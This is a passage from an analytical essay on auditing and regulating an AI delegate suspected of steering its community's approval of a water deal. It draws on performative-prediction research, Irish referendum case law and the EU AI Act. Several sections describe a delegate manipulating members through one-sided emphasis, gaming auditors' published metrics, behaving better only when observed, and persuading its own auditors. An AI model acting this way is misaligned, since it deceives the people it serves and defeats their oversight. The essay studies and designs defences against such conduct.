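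- θ is **performatively optimal** if L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ′)) for every alternative θ′. No other rule would do better on the population that it would itself produce.

In general, neither property implies the other, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes.

Deals can be stable in the same sense. In the worked example of von Weizsäcker's theory, members choosing between terms A and C prefer whichever they are used to. If A and C are the only options, both are stable, so whichever one the delegate signs will pass a review once members are used to it. But A stops being stable if terms B are also on offer, because members used to A prefer B. A deal can therefore seem stable only because the vote left out an alternative that members would have preferred.

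Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, compares stable points to echo chambers. An investigator can easily check stability by collecting data under current conditions and seeing whether another rule fits the data better. Optimality is much harder to check, because nobody has data on the populations that other rules would have produced.

A forecaster can pass statistical tests almost perfectly and still predict far less accurately than it could have. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which a forecaster announces the probability p of an event, and the event then happens with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will pass a very broad range of tests almost perfectly, though the outcomes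 are nearly coin flips and the average squared error is 0.25. Announcing 0 or 1 would have made the event predictable 99% of the time and cut the error to 0.01, but the forecaster could not learn this from its own record.

A delegate could reach a stable point without anyone planning it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a wide class of learning methods reaches one, however the population responds. The methods only need low regret, meaning that their long-run average loss is no worse than that of the best fixed rule on the same data.

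Where the process ends may depend on where it began. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a system that offers users several outputs, retrains on the ones they pick, and gradually pulls their tastes towards its own average output. If it trains only on users' picks, it can lock in any possible output that has a big enough head start. With enough data from outside the loop, it reaches the same end point from any start. The model represents users as equations, but by analogy a community should keep some record of its values that the delegate can't influence.

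Proving that a deal was performatively optimal wouldn't justify it. A rule can have a low loss because it fits people well or because it changed people to fit it, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "learning" and "steering". If the loss is members' disapproval, the optimal delegate may be the one that was best at persuading members to approve of its deals.

### Performative power

So a reviewer needs to know how much the delegate changed its members. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a company can change the people who use its system:

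P = max over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is person u's data under the company's current conduct, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the company took action f. The formula averages the distance between the two over all N people, using the action that makes this average largest.

For the river review, let z(u) be 1 if a member approves of the deal and 0 if not. Switching the delegate from its actual conduct to balanced information would change approval by 8 points, so its performative power P is at least 0.08. P could be higher because opposite changes cancel out in the approval figure but not in P. If steering won over 900 members and turned 100 against the deal, approval would rise by 8 points although 10% of members had changed their vote. P could also be higher if the delegate had more persuasive options that it never used.

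An investigator can therefore get a lower bound on P from the effect of any single action, without knowing what the company wants or how well it pursues its goals. This makes the measure useful for a delegate that learned to steer its members without anyone intending it. In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most performative power and that personalisation increases it, while competition and outside options reduce it. A delegate that has no rival and talks to each member individually meets both of the conditions that increase performative power in this model.

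Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show how to combine an experiment with data on how many people an action reaches. Online experiments had found that consistently ranking a top search result lower could distort its traffic by up to 66%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, with 70% of those coming while it ranks in the top two results. They multiply these shares by a slightly smaller effect and conclude that Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic. An auditor could likewise multiply the effect of one conversation about the deal by the share of members who have such a conversation.

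However, a delegate can have power over its members without misconduct. For example, it has some power if it moves them by 3 points with balanced information. An audit therefore has to compare the delegate's conduct with better conduct.

### An audit for the river community

The following design borrows a good deal from the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues.

The measurement starts while the talks could still fail, before members begin to adapt to the deal. An independent body asks all 10,000 members whether they would accept terms like these, and why. It asks separately how much they value the river and how much they value the reservoir, and how often they use the upper river. It also asks about matters the deal won't touch. The body keeps dated copies of the answers that nobody can edit, which avoids Habermolt's difficulty in telling a corrected record from a changed mind.

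When the delegate signs the deal, the body randomly divides its members into three groups. A *holdout group* of 1,200 receives no messages from the delegate about the deal. Another 1,200 also receive none, but an editor with no stake in the review sends them balanced information, including the flow records and what the city has earned from the upper river. The other 7,600 hear from the delegate as usual. The two smaller groups are large enough that each would still have 600 members if half moved away, died or ignored the final survey.

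The comparison would be worthless if the delegate kept quiet about the deal but still praised the trout in everyday conversations. Members of the two special groups therefore take their everyday questions to a separate assistant whose operators have never trained it on approval.

The body asks everyone the same questions at the same times for ten years, including just before the vote, and doesn't mention the delegate. It announces its main comparison in advance so that nobody can pick a flattering one later. It can also check its own method for faults. Velez and colleagues did this by comparing two groups that had used the same unmodified assistant, and found a difference of 0.009 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce.

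Meanwhile, the operators archive every message the delegate sends, with its date, its recipient and the version of the system that wrote it.

| Part of the audit | Approval figure it estimates | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Survey before the signing | None of the four, only the starting point | How values would have changed since |
| Holdout group | 50% (deal, silent delegate) | How much is adaptation and how much is deference to the delegate's signature |
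| Group with balanced information | 53% (deal, balanced information) | Whether the same facts would work differently coming from the delegate |
| Everyone else | 61% (deal, delegate's actual conduct) | Which individuals the delegate moved |
| Message archive | None | What effect the messages had |

This audit cannot estimate the 44% who would have approved with no deal and no delegate, because every member lives under the deal. Investigators would need similar communities without a deal, or several that signed at different times, like the Chinese provinces that changed their textbooks in different years. The review does not need this figure, because natural evolution affects all the groups equally, so the difference between 53% and 61% still measures the steering.

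Random assignment takes the most work, but comparing members who talk to the delegate a lot with members who rarely do is a poor substitute, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) raise the same problem for predictions in *Actions Have Consequences*. If an expert decides who gets which prediction, a difference in outcomes may reflect only the expert's reasons for choosing. They therefore assign predictions at random and test whether the outcomes differ.

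The task is also harder because individual changes aren't visible. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a navigation company that counts how many drivers in a sample changed their route because of its predictions, and uses that share as an estimate for all drivers. By contrast, nobody can count the members who would have voted no without the steering, because they look like any other supporters and can be detected only through group averages.

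### How many members the audit needs

Researchers usually plan for a 5% significance level and 80% power. In other words, the test should report a difference only 5% of the time if there isn't one, and 80% of the time if there is a real difference of the expected size. For two approval rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people in each group is then

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a shift of d standard deviations on an attitude scale, the formula is n = 15.7/d². The last two rows of the table use the effects of open and covert AI persuasion from Velez and colleagues.

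| What the audit is looking for | Size of the difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All the delegate's messages about the deal (50% against 61%) | 11 points | 320 |
| Steering in the original example (53% against 61%) | 8 points | 600 |
| Effect of balanced information (50% against 53%) | 3 points | 4,400 |
| Just enough steering to save the deal (53% against 55%) | 2 points | 9,700 |
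| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 120 |
| Eight weeks of covert remarks | 0.034 standard deviations | 13,600 |

The audit can detect the 8-point shift from steering, but it would probably miss the 2-point shift that would have been enough to preserve the deal. Detecting an effect as small as that of the covert remarks would require more people per group than the community has. A clean result would therefore rule out heavy steering, but it couldn't show that the delegate didn't affect the outcome.

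Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for cases like this, where the difference is too small to detect with the number of people available. Their formula gives about 290 people per group to distinguish 53% from 61%, which is half the figure in the table. But the formula doesn't set a power level, and with 290 people per group the test would miss a real 8-point difference about half the time.

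Asking members how strongly they approve, rather than yes or no, cuts the number of answers needed to detect the 8-point difference from 600 to about 390. If the body surveys all of the remaining members rather than 600 of them, it needs only about 320 answers from the group with balanced information.

The survey before the signing also helps, because it lets the body compare people who started with similar views. The estimate of the covert effect had a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.018 with 2,566 people. A simple comparison of two equal groups would have had a standard error of about 0.04, and would have needed about five times as many people to reach 0.018. With the same precision per person, about 2,800 people per group could detect a shift of 0.034. The added precision probably came mostly from knowing participants' earlier attitudes, which were only weeks old.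 If the correlation between members' answers at the signing and in year ten is 0.5, the earlier survey would reduce the number of people needed by only a quarter.

The holdout group is the weakest part of the design. With 600 people, its approval rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the audit can't reliably distinguish 50% from 53%. A community that wanted to exclude fewer members could drop the silent group and keep the group that gets balanced information, since the comparison with that group matters most for the review.

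### Checks that need no holdout group

A community that refuses to treat its members differently can still look for signs of steering, but each sign is easier to misread than a randomised comparison.

One sign is how widely members' views have changed. If members care less about their own upper river but as much as ever about other rivers, something connected with the deal has probably changed them, because a general cultural shift would have affected both. This pattern wouldn't distinguish steering from adaptation, since living with the reservoir could also produce it. A broad change doesn't rule out steering either, because the models that Rahman and colleagues tested shifted people's priorities without arguing for anything in particular.

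The message archive gives more direct evidence. At the signing, the independent body could list the main facts for and against the deal, then count how often the delegate mentions each one. The counts needn't be equal, because the facts may favour the deal. But if the delegate mentions a dry summer thousands of times and the city's earnings twice, its operators should have to explain why.

The auditors also need to check how the delegate presents each side. In the eight-week experiment, the assistant treated the two sides of basic income unevenly, although nobody had asked it to. When instructed to support the policy, it often argued for it outright, without mentioning trade-offs, but when instructed to oppose it, it often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubts. It also raised the subject in more conversations when arguing in favour (3.0 per person, compared with 1.8)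 and moved people further (0.057 standard deviations, compared with 0.022).

A delegate can influence its members through its tone, its responsiveness and its validation of what they say, without citing any facts. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) separates these from the arguments an AI makes. Its coding scheme covers rhetorical techniques, flattery, and how the AI deals with the user's own reasons. Auditors could use a scheme like this to check whether the delegate is warmer to members when they praise the deal.

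They could also test the delegate with invented members. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) gives AI-run accounts a fixed persona and randomly varies the demographic details that the platform can see. To test a delegate, they might vary the date of the review instead. Two otherwise identical accounts would ask the same questions about water, but one would have a vote next month and the other in five years. This would expose a delegate that, like the one in the original story, describes the vote differently as the review approaches. But it wouldn't show whether the change in wording moved anybody.

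To check whether a delegate moved its members, the body can tell them how the delegate influenced them and see whether their approval of the deal falls. It shows a randomly chosen group what the delegate told them and what it left out, then asks them about the deal. The other members answer first and see the same material later. This works better than asking members whether they feel manipulated, because they may not recognise manipulation. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which users took some manipulative chatbot behaviour for ordinary help.

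A fall in approval is hard to interpret, however, because some members may turn against a good deal out of anger at the delegate. The body could estimate the effect of this anger by telling another random group about an equally annoying fault unrelated to the deal, such as the delegate wasting money on its own software.

Disclosure also can't undo a change in values, nor can showing members the offers the delegate rejected. In the worked example, members under terms A would normally choose B as soon as they saw it, but not after a delegate had raised the weight they put on the river. Showing them B would therefore catch a delegate that had hidden B, but not one that had taught them to dislike it. Elster's reversal test has a similar limitation.

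### Neighbours, newcomers and a delegate that knows the rules

Members of the special groups can still hear what the delegate said from their neighbours. Experimental estimates of performative power usually assume that treating one person doesn't affect another, which is hard to believe in a community that shares a river. If gossip passed on a quarter of the steering, approval in the group with balanced information would be 55% instead of 53%, and the audit would need about 1,060 people per group rather than 600 to detect the smaller difference. Worse, its results would make it look as if the deal had just enough support to survive without steering.

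The body could assign whole neighbourhoods, rather than individuals, to each group so that most conversations stay within the group. But neighbours tend to think alike, so each additional person from a neighbourhood adds less information. With neighbourhoods of 50 people and a correlation of 0.05 between neighbours' views, the required sample size rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, to about 2,100 people per group.

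People who arrive or grow up after the signing have no baseline. The body can still compare groups if it surveys newcomers and assigns them to a group when they join, but it can't know what an eighteen-year-old would have valued if her parents had never talked to the delegate. If steering drives some opponents to leave, the people who remain will differ between groups, even though the body assigned groups by lot at the start.

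The special groups also lose something. Members assigned to the holdout group by lottery might miss useful news about the guarantee and vote with less information than everyone else. The group with balanced information has less to complain about and might even be better off. Rotating people through the holdout group for a year at a time would share the burden, but people who had already listened to the delegate for five years would still be influenced by it, so the audit would measure only the most recent part of that influence.

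Finally, the delegate may behave differently because of the audit. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models an auditor who publishes its scoring rules and a platform that rewrites its content to score better while doing the same harm. A delegate that learned how auditors count facts could mention the city's earnings as often as required, but always in the last line of a long message. Auditors could make this harder by keeping some tests secret and changing them each year. If the delegate merely behaves better whenever it might be observed, a permanent audit solves much of the problem, but a single inspection before the vote does not.

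Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI system could use persuasion on the humans who audit it, so auditors would do better to work from the archive than to ask the delegate to explain itself.

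## Rules that stop a negotiator campaigning for its own deal

Even a careful audit would probably miss a 2-point shift in approval, which is enough to save the river community's deal. The community could forbid the delegate to campaign for the deal, instead of waiting for proof that it swung the vote. Ireland has applied a rule like this to its own government since 1995.

Irish ministers often have to defend deals they made themselves. Only voters can amend the Irish constitution, and some European treaties require an amendment. In the 1980s, the government planned to ratify one of these treaties, the Single European Act, without a referendum. Raymond Crotty, a social scientist and historian, took the government to court and won (Democracy International, 2008). Since then, ministers have repeatedly negotiated a treaty and then asked voters to accept it.

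### The McKenna judgment

Patricia McKenna, a Green politician, first sued over the government's campaign for the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. She lost because the judge thought it was for the government to decide how hard to push for ratification. She sued again in 1995, before a referendum on removing the constitutional ban on divorce. According to The Irish Reports' *Patricia McKenna v. An Taoiseach and Others (No. 2)* (1995), parliament had set aside £500,000 for the referendum, and the government planned to spend over £400,000 of it on advertisements and leaflets for a Yes vote. The High Court sided with the government, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by four votes to one a week before polling day.

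The four judges reached this result for different reasons. Chief Justice Hamilton reasoned that the people had created the organs of the state, and that those organs must not interfere when the people decide whether to change the constitution. Judge O'Flaherty objected that opponents of divorce would be paying for a campaign against their own side, and compared this to a government using public money to get re-elected. Judge Blayney reasoned that the government had a duty to put the question to the people, and had to do so fairly. Judge Denham thought the spending violated citizens' rights to equality, free expression and a democratic process, whether it came to £500,000 or £50 million. Judge Egan dissented. He found nothing in the constitution or in statute that prohibited the spending, so he thought the decision belonged to the government.

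O'Flaherty's objection also applies to a delegate. All the members support the delegate, including those who want the deal to end, and it learned about them by working for them. If it uses that knowledge to defend the deal, it is using a resource that belongs to all the members against some of them.

The judgment restricted how the government could spend money but left ministers almost free to speak. They could still campaign for a Yes vote and give interviews, and O'Flaherty didn't think the ruling stopped them from using state cars. He thought it unrealistic to expect a government to stay neutral on a question it had put to the people. Denham added that the government kept its right and duty to inform voters, explain the proposal and deal with emergencies.

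Voters approved divorce by 50.3% to 49.7%. An opponent, Des Hanafin, asked the courts to overturn the result because of the illegal spending. The Irish Times' *Evidence of effect on voters "speculative"* reports that the judge agreed the spending was wrongful but did not accept that it had measurably influenced the vote.

It is hard to see how Hanafin could have proved it. The result would have gone the other way if 3 in every 1,000 voters had switched from Yes to No. An experiment would need about half a million people in each group to detect an effect that small, according to the formula used to plan the river community's audit. The main advantage of a rule about conduct is that it doesn't require such proof. The earlier ruling against the spending didn't, because it concerned what the government had done and not how voters had responded.

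### Advocacy that never asks for a vote

After McKenna, a government could try to persuade voters without openly asking for their support. In 2012, Ireland held a referendum on adding children's rights to the constitution, and the Minister for Children had €1.1 million for a website, a booklet and advertisements. Mark McCrystal, a citizen, sued even though none of these materials told people to vote Yes.

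The High Court found the material neutral and balanced, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. In one of the concurring judgments, *Mark McCrystal v. The Minister for Children and Youth Affairs*, Murray (2012) described material built around slogans such as "Protecting children" and "Supporting families". The material implied that anyone who wanted to protect children should support the amendment. The booklet included a question about why Ireland needed a referendum, which assumed that it did. It left out the opponents' arguments, such as the claim that the change might weaken the constitution's protection of the family.

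The judges required publicly funded information to be "fair, equal and impartial". Murray explained that a court applying this standard should consider the overall effect of the material and not search it for badly chosen phrases. The court doesn't have to decide which side is right. Good intentions are no defence, and the officials in this case had taken great care to stay within the McKenna rules. The court will step in only if the government has shown "clear disregard" for its duties, a lower bar than the "blatant and egregious" breach that the High Court had required.

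The Irish Times' *Government in disregard of McKenna principles* summarises two other judgments from the case. Judge O'Donnell thought subtle advocacy may work much better than blatant advocacy, and that people often succeed if they can frame a debate while being trusted as a source of information. Denham, by then Chief Justice, pointed to an error in the booklet. It listed certain requirements that would "continue" if the amendment passed, and she thought this would lull readers into accepting the change.

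The river community's delegate resembles O'Donnell's trusted informant. It never tells anyone how to vote, and each of its remarks about trout or the guarantee might pass as helpful conversation. Under Murray's approach, a reviewer would read ten years of those remarks together and notice that they barely mention the upper river. The reviewer wouldn't need to show that anyone had planned the omission, so the test also covers steering that training produced without anyone intending it.

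The main drawback is that the standard depends on judgement. Experienced judges disagreed about whether the same booklet was balanced. The courts were also slow compared with the campaign. According to *Joanna Jordan v Minister for Children and Youth Affairs and Others*, the minister's campaign began on 19 October and the ruling came on 8 November, two days before the vote. The amendment passed with 58% on a turnout of 33%. Joanna Jordan challenged the result, but PILA's *Irish Supreme Court upholds Children's Referendum* (2015) reports that the Supreme Court did not find that the minister's campaign had materially affected it.

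### A neutral body with three weeks to read a treaty

Someone still had to tell voters what they were voting on, so in 1998 parliament created the Referendum Commission, a temporary body that the government set up for each referendum. A senior judge chaired it, and its other members, such as the Ombudsman and the state's chief auditor, served because of the offices they held.

At first, the commission also had to set out the arguments for and against each proposal, which is difficult to do well. In a debate published by the Oireachtas (1995), the Irish parliament, one member pointed out that people vote No for many different reasons, so nobody could present the No side as "one single coherent view". The river community would have the same problem, because some members oppose the deal out of attachment to the old claim and others because they think the city underpaid.

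Parliament took this task away in 2001, leaving the commission to explain proposals and encourage people to vote. Many voters never noticed the change. The Referendum Commission (2008) ran a poll just before the first vote on the Lisbon Treaty, which reformed the EU's institutions. It found that 66% thought the commission's job included explaining the arguments on both sides, and 32% thought it included promoting a Yes vote, even though the commission was legally neutral.

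Once that commission had met and arranged for printing, it also had only three weeks to digest the treaty, write a booklet for every household, and get it checked by lawyers and translated into Irish. At a press conference eight days before the vote, the chairman paused over a question about one of the treaty's provisions and promised to answer later, which drew comment in the media. The people who had negotiated the treaty would probably have known the answer. Anyone else given the job of informing voters will know less about the deal than its negotiators do.

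Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and accepted it in 2009. The figures for the second vote come from the Referendum Commission's *The Lisbon Treaty 2009 Report* (2010), and the results come from Holmes's *The Referendum on the Treaty of Lisbon in the Republic of Ireland* and Miller (2009).

| | June 2008 | October 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the commission's creation to the vote | 14 weeks | 12 weeks |
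| Commission's budget | €5 million | €4.2 million |
| What every household received | 36-page booklet | Shorter guide, with a longer one on request |
| Voters who felt they understood the treaty at least to some extent, early in the campaign | 20% | 60% |
| The same, at the end | 44% | 72% |
| Vote for the treaty | 47% | 67% |

In 2009, the commission relied much more on its chairman, the judge Frank Clarke. He took questions on a morning radio programme on each of the last four Fridays and wrote a daily question-and-answer column in a tabloid. This seems to inform people better than a booklet, because voters could find out what they wanted to know.

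However, the table doesn't show that the commission caused either the better understanding or the Yes vote. Understanding rose by 16 points between the two campaigns, when there was no commission. The polling company attributed this to public discussion, which had continued through a European election. The treaty's text hadn't changed, but the government had obtained guarantees from other EU countries about how it would affect Ireland, and Ireland had fallen into a deep recession. The polls also measured how well people felt they understood the treaty, not how well they actually understood it.

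The second vote also points to a loophole. A negotiator that loses a review could keep asking for another until members say yes. The Irish government at least brought something new to the second vote. A community could require its delegate to do the same and set a minimum time between reviews.

Both Lisbon commissions recommended more time or a permanent body, and Ireland set up a permanent Electoral Commission in 2023. The Law Reform Commission's *Electoral Reform Act 2022* (2022) bars the Electoral Commission and its members from promoting a particular result. The Electoral Commission's first referendums, in March 2024, were about the constitution's wording on family and care, and voters rejected both proposals by large margins.

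One proposal would have extended the constitutional idea of a family to "other durable relationships", and voters wanted to know which relationships would count. The Electoral Commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) says the commission declined to give examples because the courts would decide what the phrase meant, and it thought that speculating about future cases was outside its role. In its survey, 38% of people who voted No on this proposal gave the vague phrase as their main reason. Among all voters, 77% remembered getting the booklet, and 88% of those found it helpful, so people can value neutral information even when it doesn't answer their main question.

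The government might have said more about what it intended, but officials were cautious. A statement published by the Oireachtas (2024) cites McKenna and McCrystal as the reason for withholding all the papers of the group of officials who worked on the proposals until after the vote. Neither judgment stopped the government from giving out balanced information. But officials have a reason to publish nothing if that is the only sure way to avoid a lawsuit.

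### What the Irish rule would mean for a delegate

The Irish system suggests dividing the work. The negotiator may answer questions about the deal, because nobody else knows it as well, but a separate body with its own funds and no stake in the result informs members before they vote.

In the river community, the delegate would explain the terms to any member who asked but would not otherwise bring up the deal. An information office would send every member the flow records and the city's earnings from the upper river. To avoid the problem the 2008 commission had, the office would exist from the day of the signing and could question the delegate in writing. Everyone could read the questions and answers. Opponents and supporters of the deal could each write statements for the office to distribute, since nobody can fairly write one for everyone who will vote No.

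McKenna works because public money is easy to trace. A budget has an owner, an amount and a purpose, and a court can forbid a particular purpose. The judges left ministers free to speak, but this matters little for equality because a minister can speak to only so many people without paying for advertising. A delegate can talk to 10,000 members every day at almost no cost. If the community copied the Irish rule, banning the delegate from spending money on a campaign but letting it speak freely, all 8 points of steering would remain.

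The community would therefore have to regulate conversation, which is much harder. When a member asks where to take her children fishing, the reservoir may be the best answer. A rule against mentioning it would make the delegate useless for such questions, but allowing every relevant mention would also allow the remarks about trout. One solution is to limit the delegate to negotiating and explaining the deal, and have a different assistant handle everyday questions. Members would lose some convenience, and the delegate would lose some of the knowledge of what they care about that it needs to bargain well. The other assistant would also have to be run by operators who don't answer to the delegate's operators, or the separation would be nominal.

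The Irish restrictions also differ in timing, since they apply once parliament has passed the proposal, and the campaign that follows usually lasts a few weeks or months. The delegate has ten years to influence its members, so a ban that began six weeks before the review would leave nearly all of that influence in place.

A longer quiet period before the review might help if influence fades. In the experiments on AI persuasion, estimates of the share of an effect that survives eight weeks ranged from less than a third to about 70%. The deal lapses if fewer than 2 of the 8 points of steering are left. If a third survives every eight weeks, a 16-week quiet period reduces the 8 points to 0.9. If 70% survives, 16 weeks leaves 3.9 points and the deal still passes, so the community would need about 32 weeks. If most of the 8 points come from a small part of each year's influence that never fades,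 no quiet period is long enough.

For the same reason, the information office can't wait until year ten to start work. Giving members balanced information after ten years of steering might not bring approval down from 61% to 53%, because the steering would have changed the values by which they judge the facts.

### Would the EU's ban on manipulative AI apply?

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act (2024), which has applied since February 2025, bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems. A practice must meet several conditions to fall under the ban, and the European Commission published guidelines in 2025 on how to interpret them.

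For the rule to apply, the system must use subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The delegate's messages aren't subliminal, since members can read every word. They are true, so they aren't deceptive in the plain sense, though a regulator could argue that leaving out the river makes them misleading. The best case against the delegate is that its technique is manipulative. Under the guidelines, "purposefully" can include manipulation that nobody planned, because a system can learn to manipulate people from its training data or from human feedback. That would cover a delegate that learned which remarks members liked.

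The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting what a person or a group does, so a regulator who can show the effect wouldn't have to prove the aim. Voting counts as behaviour, and 800 extra votes out of 10,000 might well be a material change. The law's mention of groups helps because an audit can estimate how many votes the delegate changed but not whose.

**The impaired decision.** The distortion must come from "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The audit's comparison between 53% and 61% is good evidence that some members voted differently, but it is less clear whether anything impaired their ability to decide. The flow records and the city's accounts might have been available to anyone who asked. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which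 is transparent and respects people's autonomy. This condition would be much easier to meet if the delegate was the only source of those records and released only the flattering parts.

Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines discuss physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. A case against the river community's delegate would probably fail on this requirement. Members who voted for the deal get a reliable water supply and lose a claim that many of them no longer care about. They have also lost the chance to judge the deal by values the delegate hadn't adjusted, but that loss doesn't fit easily into any of the four categories. A family that went bankrupt because of the deal would have a stronger case.

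Slow, truthful and one-sided influence would probably escape the Article 5 ban unless it also led members into terms that clearly damaged their health or finances. That may be reasonable, because a ban with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover should be narrow. If it covered every one-sided message that changed somebody's mind, most advertising written with AI would be illegal.

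Another part of the Act might fit better. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if their intended purpose is to influence how people vote in elections or referendums, and it places duties on the developers instead of banning the systems. But it is unclear whether a community's review of a deal would count as a referendum, and the operators could argue that they built the delegate to negotiate.

The Irish and European rules differ most in what someone has to prove. McKenna and McCrystal require proof that the government used public money for one-sided material, whether or not the material worked or hurt anyone. The EU's ban requires a changed decision and significant harm. Irish law can require less because it only stops the spending. A community could likewise hold its delegate to a stricter standard than the law sets for everyone, since it would be setting terms for its own representative,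 not punishing a stranger.

### Company rules on manipulation

Some of the rules that AI companies publish for their own models come closer to covering the delegate's conduct than Article 5 does. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them not to steer users to pursue an agenda of their own. Its 2025 text counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering, along with psychological manipulation and hiding relevant facts. That phrase fairly describes talking about the trout and leaving out the river. The Model Spec also restricts political persuasion that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group, but it allows general persuasive writing.

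Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its assistant Claude to have. It treats false impressions created through technically true statements or selective framing as deception. Claude may try to change people's beliefs by legitimate means such as evidence and sound arguments, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. The constitution adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

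The two documents agree on a good deal, but OpenAI's rule is mainly about whose purposes the model serves, while Anthropic puts more weight on how the model affects the user's thinking. Anthropic wants Claude to encourage independent thought and offer balanced perspectives because an AI system talking to very many people could affect society much more than an individual who nudged others in the same way. That reason also applies to delegates. Anthropic's approach seems safer for a delegate that sincerely believes in its deal. Such a delegate could say it serves only its members' interests, but it would still have to explain why they had heard only one side.

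Neither rule would fully solve the problem in practice. Both companies wrote for general assistants, which usually have no signed agreement to defend, and a community might want its delegate to argue for the deal in some settings. The rules also guide a model's behaviour only to the extent that training succeeds. When OpenAI released its flattering update to ChatGPT in April 2025, the Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy. Anthropic's test assumes that the model knows how it is influencing people. A delegate whose habits came from years of adjustment to members' ratings might comfortably disclose everything it knew and still leave out the effect of those habits.

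However, a community could turn the disclosure test into a duty. Every few months, the delegate's operators would have to publish a summary of what it had told members about the deal, how often it had mentioned each main fact, and how they had changed its training. Operators who would be embarrassed to publish the summary would have a reason to change the delegate before the review.

### A total ban or a narrower one?

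The simplest rule would forbid the delegate to discuss the deal with members. It would be easier to enforce than any rule about balance, because a search of the archive would find most violations. But the delegate is often the first to know when something goes wrong. Suppose in year six the city starts delivering less water than it promised and claims that the contract allows this. Under a total ban, the delegate couldn't tell members about the shortfall or explain what the contract says. Denham's exception for explanations and emergencies is meant for such cases.

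Silence can also produce the wrong result in the review. If the river community had required 52% approval, a silent delegate would have received 50% and lost a deal that 53% of informed members wanted to keep. An information office could raise approval by those 3 points, but only if it learned the facts from the delegate.

A ban on one speaker also helps the speakers it doesn't cover. Tom O'Higgins, a former Irish Chief Justice, made this complaint about the 2001 referendum on the Treaty of Nice, an earlier EU reform. The Irish Times' *Supreme Court was right in McKenna ruling* quotes his view that the McKenna judgment had led to a dull campaign in which hardly anyone except the No side campaigned actively. The column defends the judgment, and O'Higgins's complaint is not entirely fair, because ministers were always free to campaign without public money. The Irish Times' *McKenna judgment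 did not prevent effective campaign* makes a similar reply about the earlier referendum on cabinet confidentiality. The government hardly tried to inform anyone during that campaign, and some officials blamed the court.

A silent delegate couldn't use that freedom, though. The city downstream would have no such restriction, and could pay for advertisements in favour of the deal, or against it if it had found a better use for the water. A rule for the review should therefore cover the other party's spending too, or at least require the city to publish it.

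A narrower set of rules would let the delegate answer questions and require it to warn members promptly of problems, but would forbid it to promote the deal. Warnings would need limits, because a delegate could use them to campaign. For example, warning members that "the city will never reopen talks" would discourage them from voting No. The delegate could send each warning to members and the information office at the same time, so that the office could check it and add anything missing. In an emergency, the delegate could warn members without waiting for permission. Reviewers could also compare how quickly the delegate passed on good and bad news about the deal.

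Members who ask the delegate questions would still hear from a party with a stake in the deal, and the experiments suggest that one open conversation can change opinions considerably. The delegate could begin its answers by saying that it negotiated the terms and offering to pass the question to the information office. The disclosure might not help much, since the Chinese students knew who controlled their textbooks and the books influenced them anyway. But the offer would give members somewhere else to ask, which the river community's members don't have.

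A training objective that gives the delegate no credit for changing members' minds removes part of its incentive to break these rules, while the rules cover side effects that the objective misses. Enforcement should rely mainly on the archive, because the audit can confirm only large effects and the Irish challengers failed when they had to prove that a campaign had changed the result. The community should also decide before the signing what happens if the delegate breaks the rules, because Irish courts twice found that a government had campaigned illegally and the result stood both times. For example, the community could suspend the delegate from all contact with members and hold the review again after a quiet period.
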